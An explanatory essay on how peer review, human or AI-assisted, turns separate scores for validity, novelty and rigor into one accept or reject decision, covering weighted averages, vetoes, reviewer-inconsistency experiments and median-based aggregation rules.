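# Combining verdicts on validity, novelty and rigor into one accept or reject decision

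## From separate verdicts to one decision

In peer review, researchers judge a paper before a journal or conference publishes it. At a large machine learning conference, three or four reviewers usually read, comment on and score each submission. An area chair then reads their reviews and recommends acceptance or rejection. Developers have recently built AI reviewers as well, some to assist human reviewers and some to grade papers written by other AI systems. Many of these systems, like the forms that human reviewers fill in, ask separately whether the result is valid, whether it is new and whether the work behind it is rigorous. An aggregation rule then turns the answers into a single decision to accept or reject. The rule may be an average with a cutoff, a list of conditions that a paper must meet, or the judgment of a person or model that reads all the answers. Two rules can produce opposite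 decisions from the same answers, so a system can answer every question correctly and still make the wrong decision about the paper.

### Why split the judgment at all

It is hard to check whether a paper deserves acceptance. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) call a task fuzzy if it has no clear evaluation criteria, and hard to supervise if human judgment of it is systematically flawed. They write about AI systems that do safety research, but the description also fits reviewing. One remedy they discuss is to break the task into pieces that a person can check. Someone who knows too little about a subfield to tell whether a paper advances it may well be able to confirm that two of its tables contradict each other, once an AI helper has quoted the lines. A sub-check is a narrow question of this kind that a helper answers pass or fail, and several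 sub-checks may feed one criterion. Splitting the task helps only if each piece is easier to judge correctly than the whole, and Bowkis and colleagues expect that experts will still disagree about some pieces.

*TreeReview* (Chang, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows how a system can combine answers to narrow questions into one review. A model reads the submitted paper's title, abstract and table of contents and writes up to five broad questions on topics such as novelty, method and significance. It splits these into narrower questions, forming a tree at most four levels deep. For each question at the bottom, the system selects the three most relevant passages of the paper, and a model answers from those passages and cites them. The model then works upward, merging the narrow answers into an answer to the broader question above them and asking up to two follow-up questions if the narrow answers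 are not enough. At the top, it writes the review with access to the whole paper.

It is less clear whether such help lets non-experts judge well. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) had people answer difficult questions while chatting with an unreliable AI assistant. The participants did better than both the assistant alone and their own unaided scores. In the experiments in *Confirmation bias* (2025), more structured protocols did no better than simply letting people consult the model. NeurIPS's *AI-Assisted Reviewing Experiment* (2026) is designed to make the comparison on real conference submissions. For each paper, it randomly assigns reviewers to work alone, with a chatbot and minimal guidance, or with a chatbot and structured guidance.

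The case is stronger for finding errors. The AAAI-26 conference, a large general AI meeting, attached an AI review to each of the 22,977 papers in full review. The system examines a paper in five stages (story, presentation, evaluations, correctness, significance) and then compiles one review. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, tested it on 783 errors that a model had planted in published papers. A single prompt asking for a review caught 43% of them, while the stage aimed at the relevant kind of error caught 61% and the compiled review caught 64%. On errors of significance, however, the dedicated stage caught 53% and the compiled review only 45%, so the compiled review left out some problems that the stage had found. These figures don't account for false alarms. They also don't cover accept or reject decisions, because the conference wanted no scores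 or recommendation from the system.

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Final Decisions*, had language models write a summary, criticisms and suggestions for each paper and then accept or reject it. Neighboring steps of the written review fitted together fairly well, but the final decisions did not consistently follow from the model's own criticisms and suggestions. Bowkis and colleagues regard recombining separate answers as an open problem in its own right. Existing methods mostly assume that answers combine as neatly as the steps of a deduction, but real answers are uncertain, and their errors are correlated when they come from the same model or rest on the same assumption.

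### Validity, novelty and rigor

A criterion score is the number or grade that a paper gets on one question. Validity is whether the central claim holds up, which requires proofs without gaps and experiments that test what they are meant to test. Novelty is how much the paper's result, method or framing differs from earlier work. Rigor is the care and thoroughness of the work, including fair baselines, repeated runs and enough detail for someone else to repeat it. Validity and rigor often go together, but a paper can have one without the other. A team may carefully repeat an experiment twenty times without noticing that the test questions had leaked into the training data, while a single hasty run may point to a true conclusion.

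Conference forms divide the judgment a little differently. The table compares the three criteria with the fields in NeurIPS's *Reviewer Guidelines* (2022), the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML)'s *Reviewer Instructions* (2026), and the *Reviewer Guidelines* (2025) for AISTATS 2026, a conference on AI and statistics.

| Question | NeurIPS 2022 | ICML 2026 | AISTATS 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
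| Validity | Soundness, 1–4 | Soundness, 1–4 | Soundness: at most minor errors, or major errors |
| Rigor | Soundness | Soundness | Soundness, with reproducibility asked separately |
| Novelty | Contribution, 1–4 | Originality, 1–4 | Novelty, four grades |
| Importance | Contribution | Significance, 1–4 | Significance, three grades |
| Writing | Presentation, 1–4 | Presentation, 1–4 | Clarity, in words |
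| Overall | 1–10 | 1–6 | 1–7 |

All three forms combine validity and most of rigor into one soundness rating. A low rating can mean that the result is false or merely that the evidence is thin, and readers can tell which only from the reviewer's comments.

The forms also give no formula for the overall score. NeurIPS added the separate ratings in 2022 so that area chairs could follow a reviewer's reasoning more easily, and ICML asks reviewers to explain how they weighed the dimensions. Reviewers therefore choose their own weights, and the resulting variation in decisions is called commensuration bias. The wording of the 2022 NeurIPS scale does suggest a rule. Every overall score of 4 or higher describes a paper that is at least technically solid, and 3 is the highest score whose description mentions technical flaws, regardless of the paper's originality. Under NeurIPS's *Reviewing Guidelines*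 (2026), the same criterion means different things for different kinds of paper. A negative result has to be surprising, for example, and a theory paper needs no experiments, so a fixed sub-check that requires strong experimental baselines would wrongly fail a good theory paper.

### A running example

Suppose a paper proposes a new training method and reports large gains, with many repeated runs and careful comparisons. One AI helper notices that some test questions seem to appear in the training data. The helpers give the paper 3 out of 10 for validity, 9 for novelty and 8 for rigor. The cutoff for acceptance is 6.

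With equal weights, the paper averages (3 + 9 + 8) / 3 = 6.67, and the rule accepts it. If validity counts for half and the other two criteria for a quarter each, the average is 0.5 × 3 + 0.25 × 9 + 0.25 × 8 = 5.75, and the rule rejects it. Both rules are compensatory, meaning that a high score on one criterion can make up for a low score on another. A veto rejects a paper for failing one criterion, whatever its other scores. A veto on validity scores below 4 would reject this paper because it scored 3.

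If validity has weight *w* and the other two criteria share the rest equally, the combined score is 3*w* + 8.5(1 − *w*) = 8.5 − 5.5*w*, which falls to the cutoff of 6 when *w* is about 0.455. A committee would therefore accept the paper with 45% of the weight on validity but reject it with 46%. Under equal weights, validity could drop to 1 and the paper would still average exactly 6. A validity score of 4 instead of 3 would satisfy the veto and put both averages above the cutoff, so all the rules would accept the paper. One point of noise in one helper's score is therefore enough to change the outcome under two of the rules.

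### Two kinds of error

If the leak is real and accounts for the gains, the paper has a fatal flaw (a defect that invalidates its central claim), and its acceptance under the equal-weights rule is a false acceptance. If the helper misread the appendix and there was no leak, a good paper was rejected because of the veto.

The false acceptance rate is the share of papers deserving rejection that the procedure accepts, and the false rejection rate is the share of papers deserving acceptance that it rejects. Many tables label them FPR and FNR, for false positive rate and false negative rate. If 5 of 20 papers deserve acceptance, and the procedure accepts 4 of those 5 and 6 of the other 15, its false rejection rate is 1 in 5 (20%) and its false acceptance rate is 6 in 15 (40%).

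Plain accuracy here is 13 correct out of 20, or 65%. A procedure that rejects everything scores higher, with 15 out of 20, or 75%. Balanced accuracy removes that advantage by averaging a procedure's accuracy on good papers with its accuracy on bad papers. The first procedure scores (80% + 60%) / 2 = 70%, and rejecting everything scores (0% + 100%) / 2 = 50%, the same as random guessing would average.

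The base rate is the share of all submissions that a venue accepts. If the venue's decisions define which papers deserve acceptance, the base rate in this example is 5 in 20, or 25%. It affects what share of the procedure's acceptances are correct. The procedure accepted 10 papers, but only 4 deserved it. With the same two error rates but 10 deserving papers among the 20, it would accept 8 deserving papers and 4 undeserving ones. Balanced accuracy is 70% in both cases, so it doesn't show how many of the accepted papers are undeserving.

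AUC (area under the curve) measures ranking and needs no cutoff. It is the chance that a randomly chosen accepted paper scores higher than a randomly chosen rejected one. Suppose two accepted papers score 8 and 5, and three rejected papers score 7, 4 and 3. The accepted paper scores higher in five of the six possible pairs (all but the 5 against the 7), so the AUC is 0.83. A reviewer can rank papers well and still make bad decisions if its cutoff is in the wrong place. Konan, Liu and Liu (2026), in *PaperScorer*, found this problem with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which ranked machine learning papers fairly well but rejected far more than it accepted on a test set where half the papers had been accepted.

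### The human decisions behind the answer key

Computing any of these measures requires knowing which papers should be accepted. Nobody has a list of these, so researchers use conference decisions instead. The usual source is ICLR, the International Conference on Learning Representations, because it publishes reviews and decisions for rejected papers as well as accepted ones. NeurIPS has twice tested how far such decisions can be trusted by sending the same papers to two separate committees.

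*Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) describes the 2014 experiment, which Cortes and Lawrence ran as program chairs. They took about a tenth of the 1,678 submissions and split the reviewers into two committees at random and the area chairs by hand, to spread expertise evenly. Each paper went through the whole process twice, including the authors' replies. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2021 with a random tenth of 9,122 submissions, as reported in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023). They assigned each paper two area chairs and twice the usual number of reviewers, then split these people at random between two copies of the paper. The committees did not know a second copy existed.

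| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers compared | 166 | 882 |
| Accepted by both committees | 22 | 99 |
| Accepted by only one | 43 | 203 |
| Rejected by both | 101 | 462 |
| Withdrawn by the authors after first reviews | not counted | 118 |
| Share on which the committees disagreed | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Disagreement expected from random decisions | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Share of accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49.4% | 50.6% |

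The committees did better than chance, though by less than many people expected, and about half of each accepted list would have changed with a different committee. The 23.0% for 2021 also slightly understates disagreement, because it counts withdrawn papers as agreements. Huang (2026), in *The Review Lottery*, leaves them out and gets 26.6%.

The same counts give human error rates if one 2021 committee's decisions are treated as correct and the other's are graded against them, excluding withdrawn papers. The second committee rejected 107 of the 206 papers the first accepted, a false rejection rate of 52%, and accepted 96 of the 558 the first rejected, a false acceptance rate of 17%. Balanced accuracy is about 65%. In *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*, Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026) use this as the human benchmark for the reviewer inside the AI Scientist, their system for writing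 and judging papers. The benchmark measures how well one expert panel predicts another's decisions, which is a much lower standard than judging papers correctly.

Much of the disagreement seems to arise because papers are borderline. Beygelzimer and colleagues asked the area chairs and senior area chairs of split papers what had happened, and 48% of the answers were that the paper could have gone either way. In other cases, one committee had found a wrong proof, a methodological flaw or a close earlier paper that the other had missed. A good sub-check might catch such problems. But on 24 papers, the two committees reached opposite decisions even though each was unanimous. Cortes and Lawrence fitted a statistical model to the 2014 scores and, after correcting for harsh and lenient reviewers, attributed half of the variation to opinions particular to individual reviewers. They point out that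 reviewers judge subjective criteria such as novelty alongside more objective ones such as rigor.

Cortes and Lawrence observe that two committees could agree perfectly and still be wrong, for example if both picked papers by the length of the reference list. When they compared the 2014 scores with later citations, they found no correlation among accepted papers and some among rejected ones. They concluded that the process was good at identifying poor papers and poor at identifying good ones. Citations are a crude measure of worth, but the finding suggests that conference decisions are a more reliable standard for spotting weak papers than for picking the best. The 2021 data support this. If the conference had accepted only the papers its committees chose for talks and short highlights, one committee would have rejected 88.8% of the other's picks.

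No such experiment exists for ICLR. Huang estimated from public scores that two committees would disagree on 20 to 25% of ICLR papers. That may be too low, because with four reviewers per paper the same method gave 21.9% for NeurIPS 2021, where the measured rate was 26.6%. Noise of this size limits the score of any reviewer graded on conference decisions. Konan and colleagues estimate that even an ideal predictor would reach only about 80% accuracy on a set with equal numbers of accepted and rejected papers. Their calculation assumes that 14.5% of submissions would be accepted by both committees, but the 2021 table gives 11.2%, or 13.0% without withdrawals, so the ceiling is probably a few points lower.

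## Weighing the criteria

Both averages in the running example are weighted sums. In general, if a paper scores x₁, x₂ and x₃ on three criteria, and a committee gives the criteria weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ that add up to 1, the combined score is

S = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃

Program chairs can set the weights by hand, or they can estimate from past reviews how reviewers already weigh the criteria.

### Nominal weight and real influence

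A criterion affects the ranking only if papers score differently on it. If every paper scores 7 for rigor, rigor has no influence, whatever its weight. A criterion's influence is roughly its weight times the spread of its scores. Suppose a committee weights three criteria equally, and the standard deviation of the scores (their typical distance from the average) is 0.5 for validity, 1 for rigor and 2 for novelty. If the three vary independently, the variance of the total is proportional to 0.25 + 1 + 4 = 5.25. Novelty accounts for 76% of that, rigor for 19% and validity for 5%, so the committee is mostly ranking papers by novelty despite the equal weights. An AI helper that gives almost every paper a 6 or 7 for validity would produce a spread this small for that criterion.

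The usual remedy is to put the scores on a common scale before adding them, by dividing each criterion's scores by their standard deviation or replacing them with ranks. Cook (2013), in *Robustness of equal weights*, quotes the psychologist Daniel Kahneman describing this step. But the spread of a criterion's scores includes noise as well as real differences between papers, and rescaling does not separate the two.

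Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, distinguish a criterion's nominal weight from its real weight. In their experiments, a language model scores AI-written answers on several criteria. They define a criterion's gain as the average score of answers that truly satisfy it minus the average score of answers that don't. The criterion's real weight is its nominal weight times its gain. If a judge gives sound papers 8 and unsound papers 4 for validity, but gives novel papers 7 and unoriginal ones 6 for novelty, the gains are 4 and 1. With equal nominal weights, a real difference in validity would count four times as much as one in novelty.

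Fan and colleagues then used the correct labels to rescale every criterion to the same gain, and accuracy fell, partly because dividing by a small gain also enlarges the random errors in that criterion's scores. With Mistral-7B, a small open model, as the judge, the share of groups of answers ranked in exactly the right order dropped from 75.3% to 70.3% on one dataset and from 14.9% to 12.4% on another. Limiting how far any one score could move the total worked better. When they clipped extreme scores to a range computed from each group of answers, the shares rose to 77.2% and 16.1%. If a criterion's scores are bunched up, a committee may therefore do better to find a better helper for it than to give it more weight.

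### Equal weights

There is a strong case for not fine-tuning the weights. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, Dawes (1979) called a weighted sum proper if its weights were chosen to best predict some outcome, as in a regression on past cases, and improper if they were set another way, most simply by making them all equal. Earlier research had shown that proper models predict numerical outcomes, such as graduate students' grades, better than experts' intuition does. Dawes presented evidence that improper models also beat intuition, and found equal weights "quite robust" for such predictions.

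In *The surprising power of simple predictions*, Harford (2026) retells how Dawes predicted whether couples were happy by comparing how often they had sex with how often they argued. In a colleague's data, 28 of the 30 happy couples had sex more often than they argued, and none of the 12 unhappy couples did. The rule was right about 40 of 42 couples without any fitted weights.

Equal weights do well partly because weights fitted to a sample also reflect its chance patterns. Cook quotes Kahneman as saying that an equal-weight formula is likely to predict new cases about as accurately as the regression that was best in the original sample. Equal weights also do well because moderate changes in the weights barely change a ranking when the criteria tend to rise and fall together. Suppose three criteria have the same spread and each pair has a correlation of 0.5. A total that counts validity twice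 then has a correlation of 0.98 with an equally weighted total. If the scores follow a bell curve and the committee accepts the top half, the two totals lead to different decisions on about 5.6% of papers.

The few papers whose outcome depends on the weights may be the ones that matter most. They are strong on one criterion and weak on another, as a paper with a suspected fatal flaw is likely to be. Dawes also had something measurable to predict, such as grades or happiness. A committee that wants to accept good papers has no such measure of quality, so it can't check whether its criteria predict it.

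Medical researchers have run into this problem when pooling clinical trials. They often score each trial on a quality scale to see whether the better trials give the same answer as the worse ones. In 1999 Peter Jüni and colleagues took 17 trials that compared two forms of the blood thinner heparin for preventing clots after surgery, and scored them on 25 different scales. The scales covered different features of a trial and weighted them differently. On six scales, the low-quality trials favored the newer form of heparin and the high-quality trials showed no significant advantage. On seven the reverse was true, and on the remaining 12 the two groups gave similar results. A researcher could therefore have reached the opposite conclusion by choosing a different scale.

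Jüni and colleagues recommended looking at the relevant features one at a time. The feature that stood out when they did this was whether the people assessing the results knew who had received which treatment. Trials in which they knew exaggerated the benefit by about 35% on average. This doesn't contradict Dawes, because equal weights are robust when every item helps to predict the outcome, but they can't make up for badly chosen items. The scales differed in their questions as well as in their weights, and the total scores had no significant relation to the treatment effect.

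A committee can also write a rule that turns any set of criterion scores into a recommendation. The organizers of the 2013 AAAI conference tried this, according to *Loss Functions, Axioms, and Peer Review* (Noothigattu, Shah and Procaccia, 2018). Reviewers scored each paper from 1 to 6 on eight criteria, including technical quality, clarity, novelty of the question and potential impact. The program chairs wanted to favor exciting but imperfect papers over safe but solid ones, and they told reviewers how to turn the scores into a recommendation. A strong accept required "a 5 or 6 in some category, no 1 in any category". Under that rule, a paper with a 5 for clarity and a 2 for everything else qualifies for a strong accept. The rule did not work well, and many reviewers ignored it. Eight criteria with six grades each allow almost 1.7 million combinations of scores, and it is hard to write a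 short rule that produces a sensible recommendation for all of them.

### Do better weights improve accuracy?

AI developers also have to decide how to weight criteria when they grade a language model's answers with a rubric, a list of criteria that a judge model checks one by one. Three studies from late 2026 compared ways of weighting these checks. All three used AI-written answers instead of research papers and measured whether the total scores ranked the answers correctly, so none tested a cutoff for acceptance.

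Fan and colleagues compared equal weights with their benchmark's importance weights and with weights that a small neural network learned from labeled examples. Two judge models and five ways of processing the scores gave ten comparisons. The importance weights did better than equal weights in four, worse in four and the same in two. The learned weights did better than equal weights in nine, by 0.4 to 5.2 percentage points. However, Fan and colleagues define the better answer as the one that satisfies more criteria. This definition favors equal weights because it counts every criterion once, so the experiment can't show whether important criteria deserve more weight.

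In *From Structure to Validity*, Qian, Chen and colleagues (2026) kept the criteria and the judge's answers fixed and changed only the aggregation rule. Their baseline weighted each criterion by an importance rating from 1 to 5, given by the model that wrote the rubric. They compared this with a weighting scheme from an earlier system and with combining the criteria through a hierarchy of broader topics. For both judge models, the better answer in a pair got the higher total between 71.3% and 73.3% of the time, and no alternative beat the baseline with both. They didn't test equal weights.

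Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty*, got clearer gains by weighting each criterion by how certain the judge seems to be instead of by the criterion's importance. They ask the judge about the same criterion in six different wordings, and if the verdict changes with the wording, the criterion gets a low weight. They set the weight by comparing the amount of agreement across wordings with about 2,000 earlier judgments with known correct answers. In a variant with two wordings, they kept the judge's original verdicts and changed only the weights. Accuracy rose in all 15 combinations of three judge models and five benchmarks, by between 0.8 and 9.1 percentage points, with a median of 2.3. Some of this gain may come from breaking ties, since equally weighted pass-or-fail verdicts often produce equal totals and Pan and colleagues gave ties only half credit.

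The choice of criteria mattered much more than the weights. On one benchmark, the judge model Qwen 3.8 Max, weighting all criteria equally, picked the better answer 79.1% of the time using criteria that people had checked, but 53.8% of the time using criteria that a language model had written. The full certainty-weighting method raised the lower figure only to 55.1%.

Weighting by certainty could also go wrong in paper review. The paper with the suspected data leak scored 3 for validity, 9 for novelty and 8 for rigor. Suppose the helper's verdict on the leak changes with the wording of the question, so validity gets only 0.3 times the weight of each other criterion. The average then rises from 6.67 to (0.3 × 3 + 9 + 8) / 2.3 = 7.78, so the paper passes more easily because the helper is unsure about a possible fatal flaw. It would make more sense to have someone check the leak.

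### When every reviewer uses different weights

Most conferences let reviewers choose the weights. The philosopher Carole Lee described the resulting bias in her 2015 paper *Commensuration Bias in Peer Review*. Reviewers must combine very different qualities, such as novelty and methodological soundness, into a single value. Lee points out that reviewers with identical instructions can weight these qualities differently, and that a single reviewer's weights can change with the context. She argues that these individual priorities can add up to decisions that work against the research community's goals. Noothigattu and colleagues give the example of a highly novel paper that the community would have welcomed but a few reviewers reject because they care much more about extensive experiments.

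Two reviewers may agree that a paper's experiments are thin and its idea is new, and still make opposite recommendations because they weigh rigor and novelty differently. Reading the paper more carefully would not settle their disagreement, because they already agree about what is in it.

People who grade reviews also differ in how they combine criteria into an overall grade. *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews* (Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues, 2023) collected 24,638 ratings of NeurIPS 2022 reviews from 7,740 participants in the conference. Participants rated each review on four criteria (understanding, coverage, substantiation and constructiveness) and gave it an overall grade. The paper then fitted one common mapping from the criteria to the overall grade and measured how far people departed from it. The departures were about as large as those of reviewers judging NeurIPS papers.

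### Learning one mapping for everyone

Noothigattu and colleagues propose using the reviews themselves to learn a common mapping from criterion scores to an overall score. They apply it to each reviewer's criterion scores, and the result replaces the overall score that the reviewer gave. Reviewers still judge how sound or novel a paper is, but the common mapping determines how much each criterion counts.

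The method assumes only that each reviewer's mapping is monotonic, meaning that a paper that scores at least as high as another on every criterion gets at least as high an overall score. The mapping doesn't have to be a weighted sum and could, for example, count novelty only if the paper is sound.

The next step is to find the monotonic mapping that comes closest to all the overall scores in the data, which requires a definition of closeness. Let y(i,a) be the overall score that reviewer i gave paper a, and let f(i,a) be the score that the common mapping produces from that reviewer's criterion scores for the paper. The L(p,q) loss is

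L(p,q) = [ Σᵢ ( Σₐ |y(i,a) − f(i,a)|ᵖ )^(q/p) ]^(1/q)

The inner sum runs over the papers that one reviewer read, and the outer sum runs over the reviewers. The number p determines how one reviewer's gaps on different papers combine, and q determines how the totals of different reviewers combine. If both are 1, all the gaps add up. Higher values give large gaps more influence, and if p is infinite, only each reviewer's largest gap counts.

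Data can't settle the choice of p and q, because nobody knows the correct overall scores. Noothigattu and colleagues therefore borrow a method from the theory of voting and ask which choice has desirable properties. They consider a simplified case in which every reviewer reads every paper and all reviewers give a paper the same criterion scores, so they disagree only about the overall score. They then state three requirements, or axioms:

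- **Consensus:** If all reviewers give a paper the same overall score, the common mapping gives it that score too.
- **Efficiency:** Sort each paper's overall scores from lowest to highest. If paper A's scores are at least as high as paper B's at every position, A's final score is at least as high as B's.
- **Strategyproofness:** No reviewer can bring the final scores closer to their own opinion by reporting overall scores that they don't believe.

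They prove that only p = q = 1 satisfies all three. With those values, the method scores each paper separately by taking the median, which is the number with the smallest total distance from the reviewers' scores. If three reviewers give a paper 4, 6 and 9, the total distance from 6 is 2 + 0 + 3 = 5, while from 7 it is 3 + 1 + 2 = 6. With an even number of reviewers, every value between the two middle scores is equally good, and the method takes the lowest. The medians also form a monotonic mapping, because each reviewer's own mapping is monotonic.

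The median satisfies the axioms. If all the scores are the same, the median is that score. If one paper's sorted scores are at least as high as another's at every position, its median is at least as high too. The reviewer who gave a 9 gains nothing by reporting a 10, because the median stays at 6. Reporting less than 6 would move the median further from the 9 that the reviewer believes in.

Small examples show how other values fail:

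- **q above 1:** Two reviewers give a paper 0 and 1, and the final score is 0.5. If the reviewer who believes in 1 reports 2 instead, the final score becomes exactly 1, so exaggeration pays.
- **q = 1 and p between 1 and infinity:** One reviewer gives two papers 2 and 0, another gives them 0 and 1, and a third gives them 0 and 0. The first paper's scores (2, 0, 0) are at least as high as the second's (1, 0, 0) at every position. But with p = 2, the first paper ends up with 0.25 and the second with 0.30. Raising the 2 would tilt the result even further toward the second paper.
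- **q = 1 and infinite p:** One reviewer gives two papers 0 and 1, and another gives them 2 and 1. Both give the second paper a 1, but several solutions fit equally well, and the method's rule for breaking ties gives that paper 0.5.

Noothigattu and colleagues applied the p = q = 1 version to 9,197 reviews of 2,380 papers submitted to IJCAI 2017, a large AI conference that accepted 649 of them. Reviewers had scored originality, relevance, significance, writing and technical quality from 1 to 10, and their overall scores differed from the common mapping by 0.47 points on average. Noothigattu and colleagues then ranked the papers by their median scores under the mapping and selected the top 649. The conference had accepted 79.2% of these. About 135 accepted papers would therefore have lost their places to rejected ones, changing about 11% of all decisions.

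They argue that the new list is better because it reflects the whole community's opinion, but they have no independent measure of the papers' quality to test this. Different weights may not explain the whole change, because real decisions also draw on written comments and discussion, which the mapping leaves out.

### Objections to the median

Barceló, Duarte and colleagues (2022), in *No Agreement Without Loss*, object that the median discards too much information. Suppose four reviewers give one paper 8, 8, 3 and 8, and another 8, 8, 9 and 8. Under the median, both papers get a final score of 8. The 3 has no effect, even though it may come from the only reviewer who noticed a broken proof. With p = q = 2, the final score in this simplified case is the average, so the papers get 6.75 and 8.25.

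Barceló and colleagues therefore propose another axiom, consistency. If one paper's sorted scores are at least as high as another's at every position and higher in at least one, its final score must be higher. They prove that no method can satisfy consensus, consistency and strategyproofness together if small changes in the scores cause only small changes in the result. A conference has to choose between a method that responds to every reviewer and one that reviewers can't manipulate. If the conference mainly worries about missing a fatal flaw, responding to a lone low score seems more important than preventing manipulation.

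A more serious objection is to the assumption that all reviewers give a paper the same criterion scores, since real reviewers often disagree about how sound or novel a paper is. Barceló and colleagues show that when reviewers' criterion scores differ, suitably modified versions of consensus and efficiency still hold for some choices of p and q, but strategyproofness fails. The final scores can jump after a tiny change in the data, so a reviewer can gain a lot from an arbitrarily small lie.

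The organizers of AAAI 2022 used the method only to identify reviews with large commensuration bias. This is safer than replacing the scores automatically, because a person can check each of these reviews and decide whether the reviewer had a good reason for the overall score.

### How ICLR reviewers weigh criteria

Kitch and Shah (2026), in *Learning What Evaluators Value*, studied a much larger set of reviews: 75,859 from ICLR 2026, covering 19,494 submissions. Each review scores soundness, presentation and contribution from 1 to 4 and gives an overall rating of 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10. Kitch and Shah also look for a monotonic mapping, but they want to know how close it is to a weighted sum. They choose the mapping that minimizes

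(average squared gap from the reviewers' ratings) + λ × (average squared distance from the nearest weighted sum)

The mapping can take any monotonic shape if λ is 0, but it must be a weighted sum if λ is infinite. The value of λ is chosen by trying many values on part of the data and keeping the one that best predicts the ratings in the rest.

The best value was 0, and the pure weighted sum predicted worst of all the settings tried. The weighted sum did badly because it gives an extra point on one criterion the same effect regardless of the paper's other scores. In fact, an extra point raises the overall rating by about 0.4 when the other two scores are 1s and 2s, and by about 1.2 when they are 3s and 4s.

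Reviewers therefore seem to combine the criteria more as if they were multiplying them than adding them. With equal weights, the paper with the suspected leak averages about 6.7, above the cutoff of 6. Its geometric mean, the cube root of 3 × 9 × 8, is exactly 6. Unlike a veto, multiplication still lets high scores offset a low one, but it penalizes a very low score more than an average does.

A weighted sum can still be good enough for prediction, as Dawes found. Kitch and Shah also fitted their method to hotel ratings on Tripadvisor. Compared with a weighted sum, it removed 54% to 69% of the error from using the wrong mapping, but reduced total prediction error by only 8% to 12%, because most of that error was noise in the ratings. They suspect a weighted sum may be enough for predicting overall scores from noisy data, but expect a flexible mapping to help more when the aim is to learn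 what reviewers value.

Fitted weights can be misleading about those values. Suppose reviewers recommend a paper only if it is both sound and novel. Of 50 papers, 10 are both, 30 are only sound and 10 are only novel. A least-squares fit without a constant term gives soundness a weight of 0.14 and novelty a weight of 0.43, although the reviewers' rule treats the two alike. Soundness gets less weight only because so many papers are sound without being novel. Kitch and Shah prove that a fit of this kind can reverse the order of importance.

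They also compare the criteria by measuring how much each one improves the prediction of the overall rating, averaged over the orders in which the criteria can enter the model. Contribution accounts for 47% of the predictive power, followed by soundness and then presentation. This measure doesn't assume that the overall rating is a weighted sum, but it still depends on how much the scores vary. If almost every submission gets a 3 for soundness, soundness explains little of the variation in overall ratings, even if a 1 would get any paper rejected. The 47% is therefore not a good reason to give contribution nearly half the weight in an automated reviewer.

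Kitch and Shah measure commensuration bias as the gap between a reviewer's overall rating and the rating the common mapping produces from that reviewer's criterion scores. The median gap is about 0.8 points, and 1% are larger than 3 points. Small gaps can matter because so many papers are close to the cutoff. In their simplified model, the conference accepts the 29% of papers with the highest average ratings. Changing the rating of one randomly chosen reviewer per paper by one step would flip the decision for about 30% of submissions.

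Replacing every overall rating in this model with the one from the common mapping changed about 16% of the decisions. If the number of acceptances stays the same, about 28% of the accepted papers are replaced, compared with 21% in the IJCAI experiment. The ICLR figure isolates the effect of the mapping better because it compares two versions of the same simplified process rather than a formula with real decisions.

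The 16% is still a rough estimate. Kitch and Shah note that area chairs make the real decisions, and that a reviewer may have a valid reason for a rating that none of the criteria covers. Reviewers also have to choose ratings two points apart, while the common mapping can produce any value in between, so rounding alone could put a reviewer who agreed with the mapping perfectly off by as much as a point. However, some reviewers may decide on the overall rating first and then choose criterion scores to match, which would hide real differences in how they weigh the criteria.

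### Comparing people with language models

The same method can show how a language model weighs criteria. Kitch and Shah used human and AI reviews of the same ICLR 2024 papers. The AI reviews came from OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, two 2024 models that are far behind today's best. The results are therefore weak evidence of how current models weigh criteria.

| | Human reviewers | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B |
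|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews | 27,857 | 27,857 | 27,834 |
| Inconsistency (average squared gap from the group's own best-fitting mapping) | 1.25 | 0.32 | 1.14 |
| Average squared distance from the human mapping | – | 0.97 | 5.16 |

GPT-4o was about a quarter as inconsistent as the thousands of human reviewers, but Llama, though also a single model, was almost as inconsistent as they were. Taking square roots gives a typical distance from the human mapping of about 1 point on the 10-point scale for GPT-4o and about 2.3 points for Llama. These distances don't show whether a model weighted the criteria differently or gave higher or lower scores overall.

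The mappings also differed in shape. For human reviewers, each extra point for presentation was worth about the same. For GPT-4o, each extra point was worth less than the last when soundness and contribution were both 2, and more than the last when both were 3.

A model that has to choose its own weights may consistently choose the wrong ones, and averaging more of its reviews won't remove the error. When human reviewers weigh the criteria differently, averaging three or four reviews cancels out some of their differences.

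## Vetoes for fatal flaws

Under a compensatory rule, high scores for novelty and rigor can offset a low score for validity, which makes little sense if the paper's central claim is false. A veto prevents this, but it also means that one mistaken verdict can get a good paper rejected.

### Why novelty can't make up for invalidity

Novelty measures how much readers would learn from a paper if its central claim were true. If the claim is false, they learn nothing from it, however new it is. A surprising false claim may do more harm than a familiar one, because readers have fewer earlier results to check it against. Rigor doesn't help either, since carefully repeating a flawed experiment reproduces the flaw. A paper with a false central claim may still contain something useful, such as a new dataset, but its authors can resubmit the dataset with a claim that it supports.

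This argument covers only confirmed flaws, but a low validity score often reflects a suspicion. Suppose that accepting a sound paper brings a benefit *b*, accepting an invalid one does harm *c*, and rejecting a paper brings neither. If the paper is sound with probability *p*, accepting it is worthwhile when *pb* > (1 − *p*)*c*, or *p* > *c*/(*b* + *c*). If *b* equals *c*, the paper needs a better than 50% chance of being sound. If it is so novel that *b* is twice *c*, a chance above 33% is enough. Novelty can therefore justify a bigger risk of being wrong, but no amount of it justifies accepting a paper when *p* is 0, so a veto suits established flaws much better than doubts.

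### Forms of veto

The simplest veto is a minimum score for a criterion. The paper in the running example scored 3 for validity, below the minimum of 4, although its average of 6.67 was above the cutoff of 6.

The argument above supports a minimum score only for validity. A careful replication that scores 9 for validity, 2 for novelty and 9 for rigor also averages 6.67. A minimum of 4 for novelty would reject it even though its result is true. A venue with limited space may want that, but its reason would be to prioritize new work rather than to keep out false claims.

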